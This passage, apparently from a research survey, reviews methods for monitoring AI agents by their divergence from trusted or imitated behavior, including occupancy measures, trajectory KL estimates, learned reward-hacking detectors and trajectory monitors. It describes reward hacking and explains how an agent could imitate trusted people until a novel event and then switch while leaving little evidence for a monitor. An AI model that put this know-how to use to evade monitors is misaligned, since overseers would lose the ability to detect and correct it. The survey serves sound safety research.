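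| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID rules, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Choosing between Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger made little difference in traffic, where the results were identical on three of the four tasks. Choosing between mean and range mattered more. In the COVID task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier in an outbreak than smaller ones. If the policies agreed on most other days, the mean would dilute this difference, while the range would preserve it, much as the maximum preserves a single surprising action. In the task with speed in place of commute time, the trusted network had only four hidden units, and many acceptable networks may have driven differently from it.

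These explanations are guesses, and the results are uncertain because so few policies were tested. With 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, there are only 42 pairs to rank, and a result of 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 correctly. Random scores would rank 50% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so 45.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and even 88.1% is only 2.3 standard deviations above it. An overseer would also have to choose between mean and range without seeing this table.

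The paper's other measure, the F-1 score, combines precision and the detection rate into one number. On the first task, all three detectors have a best F-1 score of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies in that task would give the same score, because seven of them are problematic.

Polynomaly flags whole policies rather than individual runs, so it suits an overseer who wants to check a new version of an agent before relying on it. It is less useful for choosing which of a day's thousand runs to review, because a policy that misbehaves in one run in a thousand has nearly the same distance from the trusted policy in all of them.

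### Comparing the situations agents reach

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the states two policies visit rather than their action probabilities. In their example of a car on a cliff road, a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn barely changes the action probabilities, but the car spends much more time at the bottom of the cliff.

The same thing can happen to a coding agent. Suppose it starts in a project folder and at each step may move to the company's live server, where it stays for the rest of the run. The reference policy has a 0.01% chance of moving at each step, and Agent A has a 1% chance. Agent B has the same chance of moving as the reference policy but swaps the earlier 90% and 10% probabilities, so it mostly searches where the reference policy mostly reads files. Each run has 500 steps, and the table gives total variation distances from the reference policy.

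| | Distance between next actions in the folder | Share of steps on the live server | Distance between locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Agent A | 0.01 | 80% | 0.78 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 2% | 0 |

Comparing actions makes B look far more deviant than A. Comparing locations reverses the ranking, because A's small differences in each step's probabilities accumulate over the run, while B's different habits lead to the same places as the reference policy.

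Laidlaw and colleagues work with the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$. Later steps count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right].$$

If $J$ is a policy's average reward per step, weighted in the same way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

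$$|J - J_{\text{ref}}| \ \leq\ \sum_{s,a} |\mu(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)|.$$

This bound holds for every reward function, including one that nobody has written down. For example, the reward could be 0 for each step an overseer would object to and 1 for any other. If the occupancy measures are close, the agent can't spend much more of its time on objectionable steps than the reference policy does, whatever those steps are. A similar bound applies to distances between action probabilities, but it is weaker by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

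The guarantee covers how the agent divides its time, so it is weak against a single harmful act. Deleting the backups takes one step, which changes the occupancy measure by less than 0.1% in a run of 1,600 steps. The car's fall is easy to detect because the car stays at the bottom of the cliff afterwards. An agent that deletes the backups and then goes back to work changes the occupancy measure much less.

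To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with flawed rewards in four simulations, three of them on subjects Pan and colleagues had also used. They counted a policy as reward hacking if it did better than the trusted policy on the flawed reward but worse on the true one. They divided each training run into ten segments, recorded whether the policy was reward hacking in each, and measured how well each kind of KL divergence from the trusted policy predicted reward hacking.

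| Simulation | AUROC, occupancy | AUROC, action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Merging traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Giving insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID rules | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy did better in all four, but action probabilities also did much better than in Polynomaly. In merging traffic, where both studies used average speed in place of commute time, action probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.98 in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, compared with 0.53–0.71 in Polynomaly. The studies differed in their trusted policies, how they measured distance and which policies they tested. Laidlaw and colleagues' set included training runs with almost no restraint on reward hacking, whose behavior may have been easy to recognize. An AUROC from either study is therefore a poor guide to the AUROC an overseer would get with other agents.

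Listing every state and counting visits is usually impossible, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The network's average score on the new policy approximates the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. This method needs only logs of both policies, so it would work even if the overseer can't read the agent's action probabilities.

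For a language-model agent, the overseer also has to describe states more coarsely than by the entire history so far, for example by which server the agent is on and which accounts it has open. If the state were the entire history, almost no two runs would share a state after the first few steps, and the network could separate any two agents by trivial differences in wording. The coarser description still has to keep the differences that matter, as does the level of detail chosen for a baseline.

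The occupancy bound is also one-way, since a small distance rules out a large loss but a large distance doesn't imply one. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) show how this causes problems in training. In four small grid games, they compared a safe policy, a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by its observed reward minus a penalty for occupancy distance from the safe policy, and asked whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward first.

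The experiments tested two ways of turning learned values into action probabilities and two kinds of divergence, with ten training runs for each combination. In one game, no penalty weight worked in any run. In two others, some weight worked in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the combination, and in the fourth, in 40% to 100%. When no weight worked, any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the best policy, which was also far from the safe one.

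A monitor has an easier task than this, because it only needs the exploiting policy to be far enough beyond the good one, measured from the reference policy, to set a threshold between them. The paper doesn't report how often that was true. Later work has also changed the divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a version that uses the chi-squared divergence, which gives extra weight to states the reference policy seldom visits.

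### Estimating distance from recorded runs

Measuring trajectory KL directly means running the agent many times, which is expensive and, with an agent nobody trusts yet, possibly dangerous. Fujikawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a fixed set of recorded runs. At each step they give the new agent the recorded history and read the probability it assigns to the recorded action, without executing anything. Let $d$ be the logarithm of the ratio between two agents' probabilities for a recorded action, $\bar{d}$ its average over all recorded steps and $\bar{T}$ the average length of a run. Their estimate of trajectory KL is

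$$\hat{K} = \frac{\bar{T}}{2} \cdot \text{mean}\left[(d - \bar{d})^2\right].$$

It rests on the fact that the KL divergence between two similar distributions is roughly half the average squared log-ratio. If no log-ratio exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, the error of this approximation at one step is at most $\varepsilon^3/6$. For the whole estimate, Fujikawa and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

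$$|K - \hat{K}| \ \leq\ \frac{T_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2}{2} \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \lambda + 6u_N\right) + \frac{\mu^2}{2\bar{T}}.$$

In the brackets, the first term comes from the squared approximation. The second comes from the mismatch $\lambda$, the total variation distance between the recorded runs and those the agents would produce themselves. The third comes from having only $N$ recorded runs, and it is the only one that shrinks as $N$ grows. The last term, in which $\mu$ is the average log-ratio of a whole run, comes from subtracting $\bar{d}$. Since $K$ can't exceed $T_{\max}\varepsilon^2/2$, the guarantee is informative only if the terms in the brackets add up to well under one. This condition will often fail for two different language models.

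The estimate still ranked pairs of agents well. Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and had every model score every run. Across the 28 pairs of models, the estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured trajectory KL and a rank correlation of 0.95. (The pairs share models, so they are fewer than 28 independent observations.) But the estimate was too high by a median factor of 7.5. This factor stayed between 7.5 and 7.6 with anywhere from 100 to 3,200 recorded runs, so more data doesn't reduce the error. A variant that adds up the log-ratios over each run before squaring them was too high by a factor of 74.

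Large log-ratios probably explain part of this. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of deleting the backups, half the average squared log-ratio is 0.42 nats, five times the true KL of 0.082. An overseer could use the estimate to rank new versions of an agent by distance from a trusted one, but would have to set any threshold by scoring versions already known to be acceptable.

Models that were close on this measure also behaved alike. In a second experiment with 100 models, each model's five nearest neighbors produced action sequences closer to its own than the remaining models did, by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the five models closest in size. The effect disappeared by about the 30th neighbor, so the measure can be used to identify similar agents but not to quantify how much dissimilar agents differ.

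Harmless changes to the software around the model also register as distance. Letting a model write out its reasoning before acting, or retrieve older steps from its history, shifted its position. In customer-service tasks, the shift from two such changes together was close to the sum of the separate shifts, with a median cosine of 0.90 between the predicted and actual directions. Agreement was weaker in household tasks, at 0.63. An overseer might use such sums to predict how far a planned upgrade should move an agent and investigate only any remaining shift, but the study did not test whether deviant agents stand out.

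The method has two further limits for monitoring. It needs a model that returns the probability of a given text, which restricted the study to open-weight models. The estimate also can't reflect differences that appear only in situations the recorded runs never reach. If no recorded run opens the folder of passwords, an agent that would send them out gets the same estimate as an otherwise identical agent that wouldn't.

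### Learning a distance from labeled runs

An overseer with labeled examples can train a measure of distance to ignore harmless differences. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trains such a measure without a reference policy. It uses 7,114 runs of agents on command-line tasks, each with three yes-or-no labels: whether the run earned its reward, whether it did so through an exploit, and whether the agent was instructed to look for exploits.

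They trained a small neural network (14 million parameters) to map each run to a point on a sphere of radius 1. Training pushed the distance between any two points toward two-thirds of the number of labels on which the runs differed. Two runs with the same labels should therefore map to the same point, however different their commands are, and runs that differ in two labels should be 1.33 apart. A linear classifier then estimated the probability of an exploit from a run's position.

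The researchers tested the classifier on 690 runs of tasks that were not in the training data. For comparison, GPT-5.4, a large language model, judged part of the same test set. The last row comes from the dataset's makers, who used several large models as judges.

| Detector | Sees the agent's reasoning | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Yes | 0.947 | 83% |
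| GPT-5.4 as judge | Yes | 0.951 | 71% |
| Small network, reasoning removed only for the test | No | 0.621 | 9% |
| Small network, retrained without reasoning | No | 0.763 | 23% |
| Large models as judges | No | 0.917 | 44% |

The first two rows understate the small network's lead over the judge, because the judge's test left out runs in which the agent was told to look for exploits but didn't use one, which are harder to classify. On the same 442 runs as the judge, the small network had an AUROC of 0.965 and caught 91% of exploits. The researchers roughly estimate that it also costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run.

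Without the agent's reasoning, the small network is a weak detector. Large models that saw only actions and results still caught 44% of exploits, so the actions carry information, but the network learned to use little of it. Combining the version trained without reasoning with the full version hardly helped. On 500 test runs, it found 7 exploits that the full version had missed, out of 167, and added 43 false alarms.

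The high figures with reasoning may also be partly due to how the dataset was made. The agents in the exploit runs were told to look for exploits, and a language model then rewrote their reasoning to remove references to that instruction. The dataset's description mentions this rewriting only for the exploit runs, so the network may partly have learned to recognize rewritten text. Belenky and colleagues dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 exploit runs because traces of the instruction remained, but this would not remove a difference in style. A fairer test would use exploits that agents found without being told to, with their reasoning left unedited. It would also include more kinds of agent, since all the runs came from three models.

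## When the reference is a learned imitation of trusted behavior

To measure an agent's distance from a trusted policy, an overseer must run that policy or read its probabilities, and often they can't do either. For example, the trusted policy may be the behavior of a company's senior engineers, who have left a log of their work but can't state the probability of their next command. The overseer can instead train a model to imitate the log and measure the agent's distance from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such an imitation and still do things the trusted people never would.

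Their paper is about training, where developers use the same distance to constrain an agent. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the usual setup for language models, in which reinforcement learning maximizes a reward minus a KL divergence penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model is an imitation, trained to predict what people wrote. A monitor that computed the same divergence would have the same weaknesses.

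### What imitation training guarantees

Let $\tau$ be the trusted policy, $\beta$ the imitation and $p$ the agent. Training adjusts $\beta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{log}}\left[ D\bigl(\tau(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \beta(\cdot \mid s)\bigr) \right],$$

where $s$ is a situation in the log. As *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes, this amounts to maximizing the log-probability that $\beta$ gives to the recorded actions. The average covers only recorded situations, so a low imitation error is no guarantee anywhere else, a limitation that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also stresses.

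Even in recorded situations, training minimizes the divergence in the wrong direction for monitoring. It penalizes $\beta$ heavily for giving a low probability to something the trusted people do, but only lightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Monitoring requires $D(p \,\|\, \tau)$, which is infinite if the agent ever does something the trusted people never do.

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes the point with coins. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitation and the agent both land heads 1% of the time. Then

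$$D(\tau \,\|\, \beta) = -\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01, \qquad D(p \,\|\, \beta) = 0, \qquad D(p \,\|\, \tau) = \infty.$$

The third number can be infinite even when the first two are arbitrarily small. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distance, the inequality guarantees that two towns each within a kilometer of a third are within two kilometers of each other.

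A learned imitation of trusted behavior can reasonably assign a 1% probability to deleting the backups. If the log it learned from contains 98 decisions and no deletion, Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for events not yet seen, gives a probability of 1 in 100. With 9,998 such decisions it gives 1 in 10,000, so more data helps as long as the situation stays the same.

### Why more data doesn't settle a new situation

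Theorem 1 of the paper concerns situations that have never come up. It assumes an ideal imitation whose predictions are a weighted average of the predictions of every policy a computer program could carry out. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\text{length in bits}}$, and the weights are updated by Bayes' rule. This method is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly.

Let $E$ be a simple event that happens for the first time, such as the company moving its code to a new server. For every program that fits the log, there is a second program that behaves identically until $E$ and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second program needs extra code to recognize $E$, compute the reward and search for the policy. If this code takes $\Delta$ bits, the second program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

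Until $E$ happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no log, however long, changes the ratio of their weights. When $E$ does happen, the switching programs together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitation therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. An agent that follows this policy has a divergence from the imitation of at most

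$$D(p \,\|\, \beta) \ \leq\ \Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

over the whole rest of the run, whatever the environment returns. (This is the trajectory KL described earlier, for the least favorable observations.) Here $K(E)$ and $K(U)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that recognize the event and compute the reward, $K(v)$ is the length needed to specify the search's target, and $d$ is a constant for the remaining code.

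The bound doesn't depend on the length of the run, the size of the log or how carefully the trusted people behaved. It is tightest for simple behavior, meaning behavior that a short instruction can describe. Maximizing reward is simple in this sense, because "find whatever scores highest" is a short instruction even when the resulting actions are complicated.

A longer log leaves fewer simple events that have yet to happen for the first time. But Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the step count, since reaching step 1,000,000 is a new event that takes few words to describe. An agent can imitate the trusted people until such an event, which adds no divergence, and then switch to different behavior. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep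 encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### How much evidence a switch leaves behind

An invented example with two programs shows when the agent incurs the penalty. The first program is the normal coding agent from earlier sections, which makes external calls in 1% of steps. The second starts with a millionth of the weight and makes only external calls after the code moves to the new server. The agent being watched also makes only external calls after the move.

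| External call after the move | Surprise under the imitation (nats) | Surprise under the trusted policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2nd | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| 3rd | 3.92 | 4.61 |
| 4th | 0.68 | 4.61 |
| 5th | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| First 100 together | 13.8 | 460.5 |

After four calls, the imitation has shifted its weight to the second program and predicts more calls like these. The total cannot exceed about 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million.

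Cohen and colleagues also interpret KL divergence as expected evidence, in this case evidence that the agent rather than the imitation produced the actions, so their bound limits this evidence too. The paper doesn't discuss monitors, but this interpretation suggests that a switch of this kind may leave little evidence against the imitation. In the earlier examples, a weak signal became strong over a long enough run. Here the evidence stops growing at a million to one after a few steps, even if the run continues for weeks.

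A monitor that adds up surprise over 1,600 steps would hardly notice 13.8 nats, because ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 16. The highest single score wouldn't help either, since every ordinary external call scores 4.6. A total over the last four steps would stand out, but only around the switch. (This agent also becomes suspiciously predictable afterwards, which a test for low surprise could catch, but an agent that switched to a more varied policy would not.)

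The overseer could stop the imitation from learning from the agent's own actions. Each external call would then keep scoring 4.6 nats, and the calls would soon trigger an alarm. But they would trigger it even if the trusted engineers would have made these calls too after the move, and the overseer can't rule that out from the log. Preventing this learning is even harder when the imitation is a language model, because it needs the transcript for context and adapts its predictions to whatever the transcript contains.

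The theorem puts an upper bound on the evidence but doesn't establish that the evidence is small in practice. Cohen and colleagues call the constant $d$ small but don't calculate it. A 300-bit program is very short, yet 300 bits of evidence would be overwhelming for any monitor that checked for the right thing. Experiments are needed to find out how low the bound is for real models.

Using total variation distance instead of KL would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent constrained only by total variation distance increases the probability of reward-maximizing actions and no others, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

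### A teacher who stops talking

In the paper's experiment, the reference was the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

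The agent started from Mixtral's own probabilities and could change them only within a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. This led the student to send empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted further silence from the pattern, so continuing used almost none. The agent also used some of the budget on a one-time switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy but succeeded only part of the time.

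GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

An agent can't stay within 10 nats of Mixtral if it always does something that Mixtral does in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the agent is farther from the human writers than from Mixtral, which imitates them, but nobody can directly measure the agent's distance from the writers.

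They also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies remained about as common with a 10-nat budget and became more common with a 20-nat budget. A monitor that averaged divergence over tokens would have rated the longer conversations as closer to normal, although the agent behaved no better in them.

The experiment confirms that a simple, unhuman behavior can count as only a small divergence from a real imitation, and that training finds such behavior. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that maximizing reward makes a behavior simple, because silence would be simple under any reward. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitation, and the experiment included no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for. In the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe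 current systems as too weak to exhibit the theorized failure precisely. Agents have become far more capable since then, so that judgment may be out of date.

The experiment also didn't test detection. The agent found behavior that diverged little from the imitation because its training limited that divergence. Training an agent against a score generally makes the score less reliable, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found for learned rewards. An agent never trained against the imitation might misbehave in ways that stand out much more.

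In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested measuring the divergence at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text. The reader had not tested this and wasn't sure it would work, but the silent teacher is an encouraging case. Most of the conversation looks normal token by token, while a much cruder baseline that only counted empty replies would probably flag it at once.

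### Imitations that are too sure of themselves

The ideal imitation in the theorem spreads probability over too many possible actions, while real imitations often spread it over too few. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. The networks predicted each movement as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. In situations unlike the demonstrations, where the networks had the least data to go on, the standard deviation collapsed toward zero.

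The divergence then becomes very large. If the agent and the imitation both have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their means differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the imitation's standard deviation falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to 97 nats, although the agent hasn't changed. A monitor would raise a false alarm nearly every time the agent entered an unfamiliar situation.

Setting a minimum standard deviation would cap the scores, but Rudner and colleagues point out that the imitation's mean is also poor in these places, so the agent would still be compared with a bad prediction. They got better results in training with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a monitor, this added uncertainty would reduce false alarms in new situations, but it would also make deviance harder to detect there.

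### Taking the lowest plausible probability

A monitor would avoid the coin problem if the reference never gave an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitation with this property in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), and the later paper proposes it as the remedy.

It keeps a weighted list of models of the trusted people and updates the weights only on actions those people chose. At each step it considers the models that are still plausible. Going down the list from the most probable, a model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything above it. The imitation then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it:

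$$\beta_\alpha(a) = \min_{\text{plausible } m} m(a).$$

If the models' predictions differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitation requests an action from one of the trusted people instead of acting itself. In the invented example below, two equally plausible models give different predictions of what the engineers would do after the move to the new server.

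| | Read | Search | Write | External call | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.01 | |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | |
| Average of the two | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.125 | 0.455 | |
| Lowest of the two | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

An agent that makes only external calls is 0.8 nats per step from the average of the two models' predictions, but 4.6 from the lowest probabilities they give. If Model A is right, 4.6 is the true distance. If Model B is right, the agent is behaving much as the engineers would, and 4.6 is far too high. The overseer can still tell from the 89% chance of a request for help that the score rests on a guess. A few steps by an engineer on the new server will rule out one of the models.

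The guarantee follows directly. As long as the trusted policy is among the plausible models, $\beta_\alpha(a) \leq \tau(a)$ for every action, and therefore

$$D(p \,\|\, \beta_\alpha) \ \geq\ D(p \,\|\, \tau).$$

A small distance from the imitation now implies a small distance from the trusted policy. If the trusted people would never delete the backups, any agent that might delete them is infinitely far from the imitation. The trusted policy stays plausible forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the policy's initial weight. For example, if the initial weight is 1 in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 100,000.

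All this assumes that the list contains the trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is infeasible in many real settings. The choice of $\alpha$ also depends on the trusted policy's initial weight, which they offer no general way of estimating.

Requests for help become rarer over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a request at step $t$, $w$ the trusted policy's initial weight and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions, then

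$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \ \leq\ |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

With four actions, $w$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\alpha$ at 1 in 100,000, the right side of the bound is about $10^{20}$, which is too large to be useful for any run that will ever take place. A toy simulation gave much better results. The imitation learned how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting from about half a million models, one of which was correct. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Roughly 12,300 of those steps required a decision, and it asked for help in 4% of them. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

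Nobody knows how to do this efficiently with models as large as today's language models. Cohen and colleagues consider a small ensemble a possible first step, but are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. If all the ensemble's members share a wrong assumption, they will agree and the guarantee will no longer hold.

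### Disagreement as a signal

Even without the full guarantee, a monitor could use disagreement among plausible models to separate two cases that a single imitation confuses. If every plausible model gives an action a very low probability, the action is a departure whichever model is right. Weak predictability works similarly, since it lets an overseer rule out an option without predicting the choice. If only some models give the action a very low probability, the disagreement mainly shows that the situation is unfamiliar, and a person should review it before anyone treats the agent as deviant.

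Tests of related methods are small, with mixed results. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of plausible set to block dangerous actions. In a simulated game with ten options, a guardrail rejected any option that was too likely to cause an explosion under some plausible theory. It rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0, and when $\alpha$ was near 1 it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as simply averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so an overseer couldn't rely on such values to avoid both problems.

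*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) does not need a complete list of models. Its method takes several existing models, assumes that some number of them are safe without knowing which, and prefers outputs to which even the least favorable models give a fair probability. If it finds none after a set number of tries, it abstains. The method was tested on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which produced pictures with a hidden credit card number. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but the method never did. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one try and on no prompts when allowed four. The test was easy because the ordinary sources were the same model and the unsafe one gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

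Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they would write, and that this overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Agents' runs are long, and if disagreement leaves 10% of the probability unassigned at every step, 99.5% of 50-step runs will contain at least one request for help. The overlap should be larger for constrained choices, such as yes-or-no decisions. A monitor that compares only tool names would therefore get fewer spurious disagreements than one that compares full commands, but it would miss disagreements about the tools' arguments.

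The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks a mentor whenever the current situation is too far from those it has already asked about. This requires a measure of distance between situations but no list of models. Because mentors can be costly or impractical at scale, Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a learner that declines to act instead. Plaut proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, such a learner has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change the agent rather than the reference. Their agent treats very large losses as possible, so after a long spell of high rewards it avoids novel schemes. An overseer monitoring an agent that somebody else built can't make that change, and must either ask for help in new situations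 or trust an imitation that wasn't trained on them.

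## Monitors trained on whole trajectories of language-model agents

Researchers have also built monitors that read a whole trajectory and return one verdict. Some learn what is normal from good runs alone, so they are baselines in the sense used here. Others learn from recorded attacks or from faults inserted into good runs, so they are classifiers of known deviance. A classifier's detection rate measures how well it recognizes the kinds of deviance it was trained on, and may be a poor guide to how well it detects other kinds.

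### Learning from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) turns logs of normal tool calls into rules about the order and contents of calls. One of its test agents is a clinic assistant that looks up keywords for a patient's symptoms, gets a list of recommended departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis assigns every tool to a level based on the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal run. It then adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. The orthopedics and psychiatry tools end up on the same level because the agent calls them in either order. TraceAegis splits a run that visits both departments into two units, each leading from the keywords to one department, so harmless reordering doesn't create new units.

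A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics", and merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools. The monitor splits each new run in the same way and flags it if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, the language model checks whether their contents fit the rules. The monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict without a score, so an overseer can't reduce false alarms by raising a threshold.

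The tests used simulated runs of the clinic assistant and a purchasing assistant, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the rest had a familiar order but the wrong contents, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but its precision and accuracy figures fit a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent, which implies the rates below.

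| Language model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: detection | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: detection | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with steps in an unfamiliar order, whichever model it used, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 with the wrong contents. Without splitting runs into units, the version with GPT-OSS-120B flagged about 74% of normal clinic runs.

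Both assistants follow fixed workflows, which suits this method. A coding agent would probably produce new units constantly, even though the order of its tool calls varies less than their arguments. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's vulnerability-hunting agent, and it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the sequence of calls. They report no false-alarm rate for that agent.

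Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trains a neural network on 5,752 good runs. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order, compresses each run into 128 numbers, and a second one tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers. It should do this badly if the sequence is unlike those in training. Another network turns the user's task into 128 numbers as well, and training moves each task closer to its own run than to other runs. For one task, the quantity that training minimizes is

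$$\max\bigl(0,\ d(\text{task}, \text{own run}) - d(\text{task}, \text{other run}) + 1\bigr) + 0.5 \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of numbers. The first part measures how well a run fits its task, and the second how normal its sequence of steps is. Both matter: the F-1 score was 0.82 with task fit alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with the two together.

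Trajectory Guard's model of normal behavior comes from good runs, but Advani chose the threshold that best separated good runs from copies in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as a search for new apps while changing a customer's phone plan. On 1,000 new good runs and 836 damaged in the same way, the monitor caught 91% of the damaged runs with a precision of 94%, which implies false alarms on about 5% of good runs. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. This is a serious limitation because agents now often take hundreds of steps.

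Advani also reports that Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, and takes this as evidence that the monitor generalizes. But neither set contains any good runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Trajectory Guard may have recognized the faults, or it may flag most runs from an unfamiliar source.

A monitor trained only on normal runs may not work at all. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in groups of agents, includes six such detectors, and three of them had AUROCs that were not significantly better than random guessing.

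### Learning from damaged runs and known attacks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained TrajAD on examples of the faults it is supposed to find. They took about 34,000 good runs, damaged one step in each, usually near the middle, and had a language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 usable damaged runs, each with a known fault at a known step. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these runs and the undamaged originals to judge whether a run is faulty and, if so, give the number of the first faulty step.

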